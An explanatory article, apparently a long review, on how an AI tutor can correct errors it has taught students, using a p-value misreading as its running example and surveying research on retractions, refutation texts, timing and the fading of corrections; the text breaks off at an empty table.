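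In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had chatbots try to talk 2,193 people out of conspiracy theories they already believed, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief still fell when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, when the exchange was framed as a debate, when the AI's replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. That AI still maintained that the theory was false, so it gave something close to a bare retraction. The lecturer writing to her thirty students would therefore lose little by sending one message instead of holding thirty conversations, as long as she explains why the chatbot was wrong.

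The studies also measured different beliefs. Costello and colleagues had people rate the theory itself, which the second chatbot had just argued against, while Spearing and colleagues asked about the wider consequences of tax policy. Madsen and colleagues had already seen answers to these two kinds of question differ, when participants called a retracted claim improbable but went on agreeing with statements that followed from it. The conspiracy studies do not rule this out. Hearing the case for one theory also raised people's belief in others that the chatbot had not mentioned, but the researchers measured this before the correction, so nobody knows whether the correction undid it.

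Almost all these measurements took place within minutes of the correction, when it is easiest to remember and when, on the retrieval-failure account, leftover influence should be smallest. Some evidence suggests that corrections by an AI can last longer. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people talked with a chatbot about the financial misconception they held most strongly, and the drop in belief was still there 10 days later. However, their average belief had moved only to roughly neutral, not to disagreement. The chatbot also had not caused the misconceptions it corrected.

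Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. In the conspiracy studies, people confirmed in writing that they had probably been misled, and soon afterwards rated their belief on the same slider for the third time, so the expected answer was obvious. Costello and colleagues reply that such effects have proved unimportant in online experiments. They also point out that the chatbots arguing for the theories raised belief substantially but had little effect on what people said they would post online, though a wish to please the researchers should have affected both.

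The writing-assistant experiment supports them. Its participants had just learned that the AI was biased, so anyone eager to please the researchers would have moved away from its position, but the participants did not. Guessing what the researchers wanted probably explains some of the 19-point drop, but is unlikely to explain most of it. A student sitting an exam is in a different situation, because she is trying to give the right answer and nobody has reminded her that her tutor was wrong.

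### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have let an AI tutor teach students something false, corrected it, and tested the same students again weeks later, though several come close. Li and colleagues planted errors in a statistics chatbot but did not test a correction. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI cut people's average belief in a misconception about psychology to 50.7, compared with 85.9 after a neutral conversation, but the misconceptions had not come from the AI. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), physics students who worked with AI "peers" instructed to reason wrongly improved more than a control group did. However, students have more reason to doubt a peer who plays a confused first-year student than they do a tutor.

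The p-value example could serve as the basis for the missing experiment. Students in an introductory statistics course would learn about p-values from the same AI tutor, and the researchers would assign each student at random to one of five groups:

| Group | First lesson | Second lesson, two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | Correct definition | More practice |
| Uncorrected | The 3% reading | More practice |
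| Retraction | The 3% reading | The tutor withdraws it and offers nothing in its place |
| Refutation | The 3% reading | The tutor names the error, explains it and gives the correct definition |
| Refutation only | Correct definition | The tutor refutes the 3% reading as a common mistake |

Every student would do ten exercises in each lesson, so that the misled groups practise the false rule before anyone corrects it. The last group receives the refutation without the error, because a refutation may teach something by itself. Without this group, we could wrongly credit the error if the refutation group beat the never-exposed group. Connor Desai and Reimers used a similar group to find out whether their correction itself made readers think of the paint and gas.

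Students would take the main test three weeks later, as part of an ordinary course quiz that does not mention the tutor. It would start with open questions about new cases, such as how sure an aunt can be that her drug works, followed by true-or-false questions about the definition. It would end with a question about whether students remembered the tutor taking anything back, because including this earlier could remind them of the correction. Half the class could also take a similar quiz right after the second lesson, and comparing the two halves would show whether the early quiz helped people remember.

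To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the refutation group and the never-exposed group, the experiment would need about 390 students in each. For a gap of 0.1, about the average in Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled studies, it would need nearly 1,600 in each. The experiment could use fewer students by teaching several topics and giving each student the error on some and the correct account on others. It would also matter less if students compared notes, since no one would be misled on every topic. However, students who caught one error might start to doubt everything else the tutor taught them, including the correct lessons that serve as the baseline.

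The researchers would not need to leave students misinformed for three weeks, which would be hard to justify. They would need the uncorrected group only to calculate what share of the harm the correction removed, so those students could take their test at the end of the second lesson and receive the full refutation immediately afterwards.

A company that runs an AI tutor could run such an experiment without planting errors. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so its records may contain students who received the 3% reading and others who asked much the same question and got the right definition. The company could write to the misled students, randomly vary the correction they receive, and compare later quiz results. This would be a sound way to compare kinds of correction, but a weaker way to compare misled students with those who got the right definition. Tutors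 make more mistakes with students who are already confused, as GPT-4 did in the Munich exam, so the misled students would probably have done worse on the quiz anyway.

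## Which forms of correction work best

A company writing to students it had misled would first have to decide how much to tell them. It could withdraw the false claim in a sentence, or explain what is wrong with it and what a p-value does mean. Each successive message in the table gives the statistics student more information.

| Form | What the tutor could write |
|---|---|
| Bare retraction | "What I told you about p = 0.03 was wrong. Please disregard it." |
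| Retraction with a reason | "What I told you about p = 0.03 was wrong. The calculation assumes that the new drug is no better than the old one, so it can't tell you how likely that is." |
| Alternative explanation | "What I told you about p = 0.03 was wrong. It means that if the new drug were no better than the old one, a result at least this extreme would turn up about 3 times in 100." |
| Refutation | "I told you that p = 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. That is false, because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. What the number means is that if the new drug were no better than the old one, a result at least this extreme would turn up about 3 times in 100. So you can't conclude that you are 97% sure the drug works." |

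A tutor can also correct the student through dialogue, by asking why she believes the claim and responding to her reasons. Researchers have compared some of these forms, but apparently never all five in one experiment.

### What an alternative explanation adds

In another experiment in their 1994 paper, Johnson and Seifert told some readers of the warehouse story that the closet was empty and that there was evidence of arson. These readers relied on the paint and gas less than readers who learned only that the closet was empty.

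This fits the model-updating account, because a bare retraction leaves the fire without a cause and arson supplies one.

The alternative explanation in a correction probably has to account for the event itself. Connor Desai and Reimers describe an experiment by Bush and colleagues in which one correction said that the closet had held cans of coffee and soda. This explains the mistaken report but not the explosions. Corrections with this kind of explanation did only marginally better than corrections without one.

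*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* includes the usual advice to offer an alternative that explains as much as the false claim did and is about as complex. This is hard for a tutor to do with p-values. The student used the 3% reading to decide how sure she could be that the drug works, and the correct definition doesn't answer that question. She could learn the definition by heart, still need a number for her aunt, and go back to 97% because it is the only one she has. A good alternative for her has to include some way of working out how sure she can be.

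Sometimes telling learners that a claim is false works as well as adding an explanation. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes a study by Lithander and colleagues that tested three ways of correcting neuromyths, which are false beliefs about the brain and learning. Some participants read each myth followed by the words "This statement is false". Others also got an explanation of about 56 words, with or without a picture. All three corrections reduced belief by about the same amount, and they were still equally effective a week and a month later.

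The reviewers call this result puzzling. The kind of claim may partly explain it. Someone who learns that the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is false can infer that they use more, but a student who learns that a p-value of 0.03 is not the probability of the null hypothesis still doesn't know what it is. Lithander and colleagues also measured only belief in the myths, not how people reasoned from them.

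### How much detail helps

Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 sets of results from 6,878 people. (This is a different team from the one that studied chatbots and false memories.) They estimated all three of the differences between the uncorrected, corrected and never-exposed groups, in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Influence of the false claim (U − N) | 2.41 to 3.08 |
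| Reduction after correction (U − C) | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Influence remaining (C − N) | 0.75 to 1.06 |

The corrections removed between 43% and 69% of the false claims' influence, depending on which two rows one compares. More detailed corrections reduced belief more. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* that calling something false or explaining it only briefly is largely ineffective.

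The evidence that more detailed corrections work better is weaker than it sounds. Chan and colleagues found that more detailed corrections went with larger reductions in belief but, to their surprise, also with more leftover influence. Both findings are correlations across experiments that differed in many other ways. Researchers may, for example, have written their longest corrections for the most persuasive falsehoods. Those falsehoods would have had more influence to begin with, so a correction could remove more of it and still leave more behind.

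The leftover influence in the table is also at least seven times as large as the tenth of a standard deviation implied by Walter and Tukachinsky's average. Selective publication could explain part of this difference. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) report that, in their data on science, small studies with ineffective corrections and small studies in which little influence remained both seem to be missing from the literature. They say they had seen the same biases in the 2017 data. If so, the benefit of correction and the influence left behind are both smaller than the table's estimates.

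In 2023 Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies of misinformation about science and reported that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the average of 0.11 combined two different measures. In some cases it used the reduction in the misinformation's influence after correction, as a positive number, and in others the influence that remained, as a negative number.

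With the invented scores of U = 7, C = 4 and N = 2, the correction removed 3 points of the error's influence and left 2. The average of +3 and −2 is 0.5, which is close to zero even though the correction removed 60% of the influence. Chan and Albarracín defend their measure as a test of whether the correction outweighs the influence that remains, and say they never claimed corrections had no effect. In their data, correction alone reduced the error's influence by 0.39 standard deviations. That is a useful improvement for a science lesson, but about a third of the 2017 figure.

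### Refutation texts

Teachers have long used refutation texts, which do more than give an alternative explanation. They state a common false belief, say that it is false and give the correct account. One example in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) says that many people believe the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, that this is not true, and that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

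Schroeder and Kucera pooled 44 comparisons with 3,869 learners and found that people learned 0.41 standard deviations more from refutation texts than from other materials. At that size, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 66% of the people who used other materials.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024), a larger meta-analysis, combined 71 articles covering 10,265 people. It included only studies whose comparison group read a text with the same information but no refutation, which makes it easier to see whether the benefit comes from the refutation itself. People who read refutations ended up with more accurate beliefs (by 0.37 standard deviations) and fewer false ones (by 0.38). None of the 26 features of the texts, readers and studies examined reliably changed the effect.

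For the p-value student, this is roughly the difference between the last two rows of the first table. Both messages give her the correct definition, but only the refutation includes the 3% reading and explains why it is wrong. Schroeder and Kucera explain the advantage through the Knowledge Revision Components framework, in which old and new knowledge compete. Stating the misconception brings it to mind as readers meet the correct account, so they can connect the two. If the student reads only the correct definition, she may store it alongside the 3% reading without noticing that they conflict.

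These experiments mostly dealt with beliefs that learners had before the lesson, so they provide little evidence about errors that a tutor introduced. The p-value error may be a mix of the two, since many students half believe it before a tutor says it.

Refuting a belief does not always change how people act on it. Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, studied 64 trainee teachers in the Basque Country, many of whom held beliefs about education that have little or no evidence behind them. One widespread example is that students learn better when teaching matches their "learning style". Each trainee read refutations of six out of nine such beliefs and nothing about the other three.

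Straight after reading, the trainees believed the refuted ideas much less than the ideas they had read nothing about. Thirty days later, their belief in the refuted ideas had returned to about its starting level, although it was still somewhat lower than their belief in the others. The refutations made no clear difference to whether trainees intended to use teaching methods based on the beliefs. Ferrero and colleagues had earlier found much the same with practising teachers, whose beliefs showed no effect after a month.

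What the trainees heard or read afterwards may have weakened the refutations' effect. In about a quarter of cases, they reported later receiving information that contradicted the refutation. A statistics student could face the same problem if her textbook or a classmate repeats the 3% reading after her tutor has refuted it.

*Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* also reports experiments in which the benefit did not last. After reading a refutation, students applied what they had learned to new texts they read soon afterwards, but not to texts they read after a longer interval. The student likewise has to apply what she learned to a new text when she reads about the next drug trial.

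### Whether repeating the error does harm

A refutation has to mention the error, but for years many researchers advised against repeating a false claim more than necessary. People are more likely to believe a statement that seems familiar (the illusory truth effect), so a correction that repeats a myth could make it more familiar and, once readers forget it was labeled false, more believable. Psychologists call this possibility the familiarity backfire effect.

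According to Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, much of the concern about repeating myths when correcting them came from an experiment by Skurnik and colleagues. People read either facts about vaccination or a list of myths and facts. Half an hour later, those who read only the facts were more willing to get vaccinated, while those who read the list had less favourable attitudes than a control group. Many papers cite this experiment, but Skurnik and colleagues never published it, so others cannot properly assess it.

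The concern nevertheless shaped practical advice. In *Debunking health myths on the internet*, researchers wrote corrections following the *Debunking Handbook* by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky. They kept the myth out of the headline, did not repeat it often and warned readers before mentioning it.

Researchers who looked again for the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens belief in a myth, could not produce it consistently. Swire and colleagues followed people for three weeks after correcting myths and never found belief in the myths higher than before the correction. They found that affirming a fact changed beliefs more durably over a week than calling a myth false, so familiarity with a myth may still weaken its correction.

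Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared corrections that put the myth first, put the fact first or gave only the facts. In the first of their four experiments, 588 Americans read a misleading article about climate change and then one of these corrections. Their belief accuracy, on a five-point scale, averaged 3.54 with the myth first, 3.64 with the fact first and 3.50 with only the facts, and the differences were not significant.

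Across all four experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues conclude that the format made little difference as long as the correction contained the key ingredients. Putting the facts first did work better on one question, which asked what share of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who read the myth first answered 77% on average, compared with 89% and 88% in the other groups. A popular compromise, the "truth sandwich", states the fact before and after the myth. In experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* found it no better than stating the myth and then the facts.

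The strongest evidence that a correction can safely name the error comes from a study in which doing so made the correction work better. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, recorded the eye movements of 74 students at Macquarie University in Sydney as they read 12 news stories, each in two parts. In one story, the first part said that someone had started a bushfire deliberately. The second part then took one of three forms:

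- It did not mention the cause again.
- It said that lightning had started the fire.
- It said that lightning had started the fire, and reminded readers that earlier reports of a deliberate fire had been ruled out.

The students then described each story from memory and answered questions that depended on the cause, such as whether punishing someone for the fire would be lawful. A score of 1 would mean complete reliance on the false cause.

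| Average result | No correction | New cause | New cause and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the false cause (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Stories in which students recalled the false cause | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| Stories in which students recalled the new cause | – | 65% | 77% |
| Stories in which students recalled that the cause had changed | – | 32% | 53% |

The reminder made students more likely to remember the false cause and less likely to reason from it. If familiarity were the main danger, the reminder should have made students rely on the false cause more. Students also remembered the whole sequence better, including the change. They read the version with the reminder slightly faster, at 219 words a minute compared with 210. Wong and colleagues think the reminder made it easier to fit the new information together with the old.

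The reminder's effect on reasoning was small and barely reached statistical significance. Students answered the questions after every four stories, so the study did not measure what happens weeks later. The reminder also repeated the first report and said that investigators had ruled it out, while the version without the reminder only gave a different cause. Some of the benefit may have come from this explicit denial. A refutation also repeats the error and denies it, so the result still supports telling students which claim was wrong and why.

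*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* explains how a correction could introduce a false idea to people who had never heard it and make it familiar, although the experiments mostly found that corrections did not backfire in this way. Corrections did seem to backfire for readers who saw only the correction in Connor Desai and Reimers' 2018 experiments. A tutor can avoid this risk by sending a correction only to the students it misled, if it kept a record of them.

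### Saying "I hallucinated that"

A tutor might also give the student a reason that chatbot users know well: "I'm sorry, I hallucinated that." This explains where the error came from and sounds more candid than a bare retraction, but the evidence suggests it won't do much to change what she believes about p-values.

Connor Desai and Reimers tested explanations of this kind in two experiments published in 2022. In the first, 365 Americans read about the warehouse fire in a series of social media posts. One group received no correction, and the other three learned that the claim about paint and gas was false. One of these three groups also learned that the claim had been a genuine mistake, and another that it had been a deliberate lie.

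People who received no correction referred to the paint and gas about three times as often as people in any corrected group. There was no evidence that the explanations added anything. In each corrected group, 23% to 28% of people remembered the correction and still blamed the paint or gas at least once. The second experiment, with 158 participants, gave the same result for the warehouse fire and for a story about a van crash. It had only about 20 people in each group, so it could have detected only a large benefit.

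Ferrero and colleagues gave each trainee teacher six refutations to read, three of which also discredited the source of the myth. Those three reduced belief no more than the others. According to *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, the passages about origins averaged 181 words, so a lack of detail is probably not why they didn't help.

Explaining where an error came from doesn't give the learner the correct information to replace it. A student whose tutor says "I hallucinated that" learns why the sentence appeared on her screen but still doesn't know what 0.03 means. The general disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't supply the right answer either, and it had no detectable effect on readers of a misleading article about economics. Connor Desai and Reimers also suggest that admitting an error could have two effects that cancel out, making people surer that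 the claim was false but more doubtful about everything else they had read. If so, a student who learns that her tutor hallucinated the 3% reading may start to doubt the correct definition too.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that corrections worked equally well whether their tone was uncivil, affirming or neutral, and worked best when they gave a detailed reason why the claim was wrong. An apology is therefore unlikely to make up for a missing explanation. A tutor may still have good reasons to admit its mistakes, but it also needs to explain the statistics.

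### Working through the error with the student

The student can learn from the refutation in the first table that she can't be 97% sure, but not how sure she can be. A fuller correction could show her with an example.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 new drugs, of which 100 work. Their trials have 80% power, meaning a drug that works has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. They count a result as significant if p is below 0.05, so a drug that doesn't work has a 5% chance of producing a significant result.

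| | Drugs that work | Drugs that don't | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Significant result | 80 | 45 | 125 |

Of the 125 drugs with significant results, 45 don't work, which is 36%. If a 5% threshold meant a 5% chance of being wrong, only about 6 wouldn't work. The student can see that the false reading is wrong and that it ignores how many drugs worked to begin with.

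The tutor should add that the 36% is not a replacement for 3% to memorise, because it depends on how many of the drugs work. If half of them worked, it would be only about 6%. The 36% also covers all significant results, including those with p far below 0.03. With 100 working drugs and an ordinary two-sided test, about two-thirds of the drugs whose trials ended with p very close to 0.03 would be useless.

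A tutor could send all this as one message or work through it with the student. In a dialogue, it would first ask what she concluded from the 3% reading. She might answer that she told her aunt the drug was 97% certain to work, because a small p-value means the result can't be a fluke. The tutor could then ask how many of the 900 useless drugs would have a significant result by chance. Once she works out that 45 would, she can answer her own argument about flukes. Her first reply also shows that the tutor needs to correct what she told her aunt as well as the definition.

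There are good reasons to address a learner's own reasoning. *Debunking myths in medical education* argues, from decades of research on teaching science, that learners need to explore their incorrect ideas and understand the errors in their thinking, because the right information alone is often not enough. The 2017 meta-analysis found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing a false claim. So asking a student to defend the 3% reading could strengthen her belief in it if the tutor doesn't answer her arguments.

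*From Intuition to Understanding* provides some evidence that such a dialogue works. Physics students took a test of basic mechanics, saw which questions they had got wrong, and explained their reasoning. One group then discussed each mistake with GPT-4o, which had read the student's explanation and was instructed to correct the misconception. The control group discussed historical physicists with it instead. Both groups scored about 51% on the first test. On a second test, the students who had discussed their mistakes scored 73.2% and the control group 62.7%.

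Students in the control group knew which of their answers were wrong but got no explanation, which is close to a bare retraction. The dialogue group did 10.5 percentage points better, though part of this difference may reflect the extra time spent on mechanics. The study can't show whether a dialogue is better than a good text, because no group read a written refutation. Danielson and colleagues' meta-analysis can't show this either, because it left out interactive teaching.

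Other experiments give mixed answers. Asher and colleagues' conversations worked better than a written explanation but took almost twice as long. Costello and colleagues changed people's minds with a single tailored message. The benefit may therefore come mainly from responding to what a particular person believes. An AI tutor can do this in a written refutation if it knows what the student concluded from the tutor's mistake.

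The physics students' AI also made errors without being told to. GPT-4o answered only 59% of the first test's questions correctly when it read descriptions of the diagrams, and the researchers warned students that it could be wrong up to 40% of the time. They found early signs that students improved whether or not the AI was right about a question, though the warning gave students a reason to check its answers.

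## When to correct, and how long a correction lasts

The physics students who worked with GPT-4o knew in advance that it could be wrong up to 40% of the time. A tutor can give a warning like this before it makes a mistake, but it can correct a particular error only afterward. The remaining questions are how soon to correct the error and how long the correction will last.

### Warning learners in advance

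Inoculation is a more thorough kind of warning, named after vaccination. People first learn that they may meet misleading claims. They then see a weak example and the case against it, so they have counterarguments ready when they meet a stronger one.

In the *Vaccination against misinformation* experiment, 137 people, mostly students, read six short stories. Four contained a false claim, and three of those later retracted it. Before reading the stories, half of the participants went through an inoculation. They read a warning and then a report of a debate about banning a food ingredient that turned out to be harmless. They rated how strongly they still favoured a ban, and the researchers told them how much the false alarm had influenced them. Finally, they read examples of misinformation and an explanation of why people keep relying on it.

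Among people who had not been inoculated, the claim still had a clear influence after every kind of retraction. Among inoculated people, a retraction from someone both well informed and trustworthy, such as the director of an anti-doping committee in a story about a footballer accused of doping, reduced reliance on the claim to about the same level as in people who never saw it. The experiment was too small to detect a slight remaining influence. When the retraction came from someone with a stake in the matter, such as the footballer's manager, inoculated people relied on the claim about as much as if nobody had retracted it.

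Inoculated people also gave fewer answers that fitted the false claim when the story never mentioned it. Inoculation therefore seems to have made them more careful in general, but it did not replace the correction. With the ChatGPT article on trickle-down economics, too, inoculation worked best when a debunking followed.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025) reports a test of a simpler warning with 208 Korean adults. Those who learned beforehand that AI can hallucinate accepted less AI-generated misinformation, by 0.45 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person with the warning would accept less misinformation than one without it about 62 times in 100. The warning did not make people doubt true statements. It helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

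ChatGPT's own disclaimer had no detectable effect on readers of the economics article, perhaps because a warning helps only people who can work out which statements to doubt. A lecturer could inoculate beginners against a particular error, such as the 3% reading, by showing them a chatbot's reply that contains it and explaining what is wrong. Greenland and colleagues' list of 25 misinterpretations would be a good source of others.

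The protection would probably need renewing during the course. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research on three kinds of inoculation. After about 30 days, the evidence that reading a text still helped was inconclusive. The effect of playing a game was no longer significant after nine days, while a video still helped after 30. All three effects weakened fastest in the first few days.

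### How soon the correction should come

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared the same correction given at three moments. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media on a scale from 1 to 4. Some saw the word "true" or "false" before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without labels.

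| When the label appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no label | Belief in false headlines, compared with no label (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more (first experiment), 5.7% fewer (second) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer | −0.08 |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer | −0.12 |

In the study by Brashier and colleagues, labels given in advance worked worst. The researchers had reasoned that if errors survive because people refuse to revise their beliefs, these labels should work best, since they leave nothing to revise. They think a label that comes afterwards is easier to remember because it acts as feedback on a judgement the person has just made.

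The 25.3% advantage of waiting is less relevant to a tutor's errors than it seems, because most of it came from true headlines, which people were much more likely to go on believing if the label came afterwards. For false headlines, the effects of labels shown with the headline and after it did not differ significantly, and even the better of the two lowered belief by only an eighth of a point. The later labels also appeared on the next screen, so the experiments did not test corrections that come days later.

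In Rich and Zaragoza's *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (2020), people read a news story containing a mistake and received the correction either minutes or two days later. Rich and Zaragoza found no evidence that the delay mattered. Walter and Tukachinsky had found that delayed corrections worked less well, but they were comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways.

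Delaying a correction could matter more in a course than it did for Rich and Zaragoza's readers, who had little reason to use the mistaken information while they waited. In two days, the statistics student might use the 3% reading to finish a homework sheet and advise her aunt.

Research on learners' own errors doesn't settle the matter either. Brashier and colleagues cite evidence that delayed feedback can work better than immediate feedback, while Kamelabad, Turano and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Language Learning With an LLM Chatbot*, cite evidence for the opposite. In the latter paper's experiment, 66 learners of English talked to a chatbot over a semester and had their grammar corrected either during each conversation or after it. The two groups' learning gains did not differ significantly, though learners had a better experience with immediate feedback. If the groups were equal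 in size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a change in timing. The chatbot also corrected the learners' mistakes, not its own, so the learners didn't have to decide which of its statements to believe.

### How quickly corrections fade

Most corrections work well at first and then lose some of their effect. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) asked 93 undergraduates and 109 adults over 50 to rate 20 myths and 20 facts, such as the myth that liars give themselves away through physical signs. After each rating, participants learned whether the statement was true, and for half of the statements they also read an explanation of three or four sentences.

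Belief in the myths fell immediately and was still low half an hour later. After a week it had begun to rise again. After three weeks, a delay tested only in the older group, it had risen further but was still below its starting level. Answers to questions that required inference followed the same pattern over a week in the younger group. The effects of detailed explanations lasted better than those of brief ones, especially over longer delays, but not among people aged 65 and over.

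Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, investigated why belief in corrected misinformation recovers. They measured belief in 16 false and 16 true statements among 612 Americans. About two-thirds then read corrections of roughly 57 words, which repeated each false statement, labelled it false and explained why. Participants rated their belief again straight away and a month later. They also reported whether they remembered the researchers presenting each statement as true or false.

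| Ratings of corrected false statements | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the statement | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| Believed it while remembering that the researchers had called it false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Believed it and thought that the researchers had called it true | 4.1% | 15.6% |

The share of ratings from people who knowingly rejected the correction did not grow. Almost three-quarters of the increase came from people who had forgotten what the correction said and now thought the researchers had confirmed the claim. The rest came from people unsure what the researchers had said.

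The researchers also calculated how much of each person's initial change of mind disappeared, by dividing the rise in belief over the month by the original fall. If the student rated the 3% reading 8 out of 10 before the correction, 2 straight after it and 5 a month later, the result would be (5 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.5, meaning half of the correction's effect had gone. About 78% of participants scored between 0 and 1. Another 10% scored above 1, so they ended up believing the false statements more than they had before the correction.

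After adjusting for measurement error, Swire-Thompson and colleagues estimate that memory of the corrections accounted for 66% of the variation in this score. That may overstate memory's role, because people who can't remember what the researchers said may guess from what they now believe. The order of the two questions made no difference, but that doesn't rule out guessing.

Forgetting matters because the false claim and its correction fade at different speeds. On the retrieval-failure account, the claim comes to mind automatically, but its correction has to be deliberately recalled, and Swire and colleagues explain that deliberate recall weakens sooner. The two kinds of memory conflict for a corrected error, whereas both support the right answer for a true statement.

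Suppose that straight after the correction the student has a 95% chance of finding the 3% reading familiar and a 95% chance of remembering the correction. If these are independent, the chance that she recognises the claim without recalling its correction is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%. A month later, the chances have dropped to 85% and 60%, so the risk has risen to 0.85 × 0.40 = 34%, even though she is less likely to find the false claim familiar.

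Forgetting the correction does not explain every case. In Rich and Zaragoza's three experiments, belief in the mistaken information rose over the two days after it was corrected, even though participants still remembered the correction. They may have forgotten the reasons that made it convincing. If so, asking the student whether her tutor took something back would be a poor way to find out whether she needs another explanation.

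### Which corrections last longest

Wording that helps people remember a correction should also help it last. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) tested this over a week with 351 people and over a month with 369. A false headline might say that petrol prices had risen 25% in the first half of 2018, when they had risen 15%. The correction repeated the false detail with a label, gave only the true detail, or showed the false detail followed by the true one.

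Corrections that showed both details kept belief lowest after a week and after a month. Calling the claim false without giving the right answer worked well at first but lost more of its effect over the month. People saw the version with both details for 16 seconds and the others for eight, which gave it an unfair advantage. After a month, all three kinds of corrected headline remained less believable than uncorrected headlines.

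When people were not certain that a headline had been corrected, their belief in it returned to its original level and in some cases rose above it. This is one of the few results that resemble a familiarity backfire effect. But people who forgot a correction may have differed in other ways from those who remembered it, such as how much they wanted the headline to be true.

A stronger correction can still fade just as fast as a weaker one. Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, tested fact-checks with and without graphs on 471 people and measured the effects one or four weeks later. Actively engaging with the graphs made the fact-checks more effective in the long term but did not stop belief in the false claims from gradually returning.

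*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks. Reminders made the effects last significantly longer. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts* describes reminders of this kind, which prompted people to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without repeating the fact-check. Without these reminders, the effect weakened after five to seven days.

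Corrections through conversation may last longer. For example, the drop in belief in financial misconceptions persisted over 10 days. But these corrections do not necessarily teach people to recognise other errors.

### Spotting the next error

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds, and judged them again. They then judged four new items without help.

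The conversations raised accuracy on the items discussed by an average of 21 percentage points, and people who had been wrong changed their minds in 81% of cases. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The decline came almost entirely from fake items, which people increasingly mistook for real.

Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation, but their evidence is weaker than the 15.3-point drop in accuracy suggests. That drop was measured right after the conversations, when people may have been tired or have come to rely on the AI. At the start of each session, before any conversation, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher), which is compatible with a substantial decline or none. Everyone talked to the AI, so there was no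 comparison group for estimating how accuracy would have changed without it.

The experiment does show that participants didn't get better at judging new items. Similarly, a student who learns why the 3% reading is wrong may be no quicker to notice when her tutor misexplains confidence intervals. Rani and colleagues also showed participants two items from the previous session, which could have revealed whether the corrections lasted, but they left those items out of their analysis.

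### Meeting the error again

The 3% reading may become more familiar each time the student meets it after the correction. Swire and colleagues describe an experiment by DiFonzo and colleagues in which people saw rumours about campus life up to nine times. Belief rose with each repetition, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On a logarithmic curve like the one they found, going from one exposure to two adds as much belief as going from two to four. One more encounter therefore matters most for an error the student has seen only once.

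Repetition before a correction may do less damage. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, people who had seen a false headline repeatedly before its correction were no more likely to later mistake it for the true one. Older adults did no worse than younger ones. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes earlier research in which repeating a retraction helped only if people had encountered the false claim several times. A tutor that has used the 3% reading in twenty exercises may therefore need to correct it more than once.

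Besides textbooks and classmates, the student could meet the error again in her own chat history. The tutor's original reply is probably still there, and she may reread it before the exam without scrolling down to the correction. Another chatbot may also repeat the claim, perhaps because it has drawn on AI-written text.

In October, Liu (2026) studied this last possibility in *When Generated Information Returns*, using simulated communities of AI writers. For each of 12 facts, four language models wrote short articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. After two rounds, each community split into two branches. Writers in one branch received their own previous articles as source material, while writers in the other received outside accounts. The experiment produced 768 articles, including 96 per branch from the fifth and final round.

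| Final-round articles, out of 96 | Outside accounts | Recycled articles |
|---|---|---|
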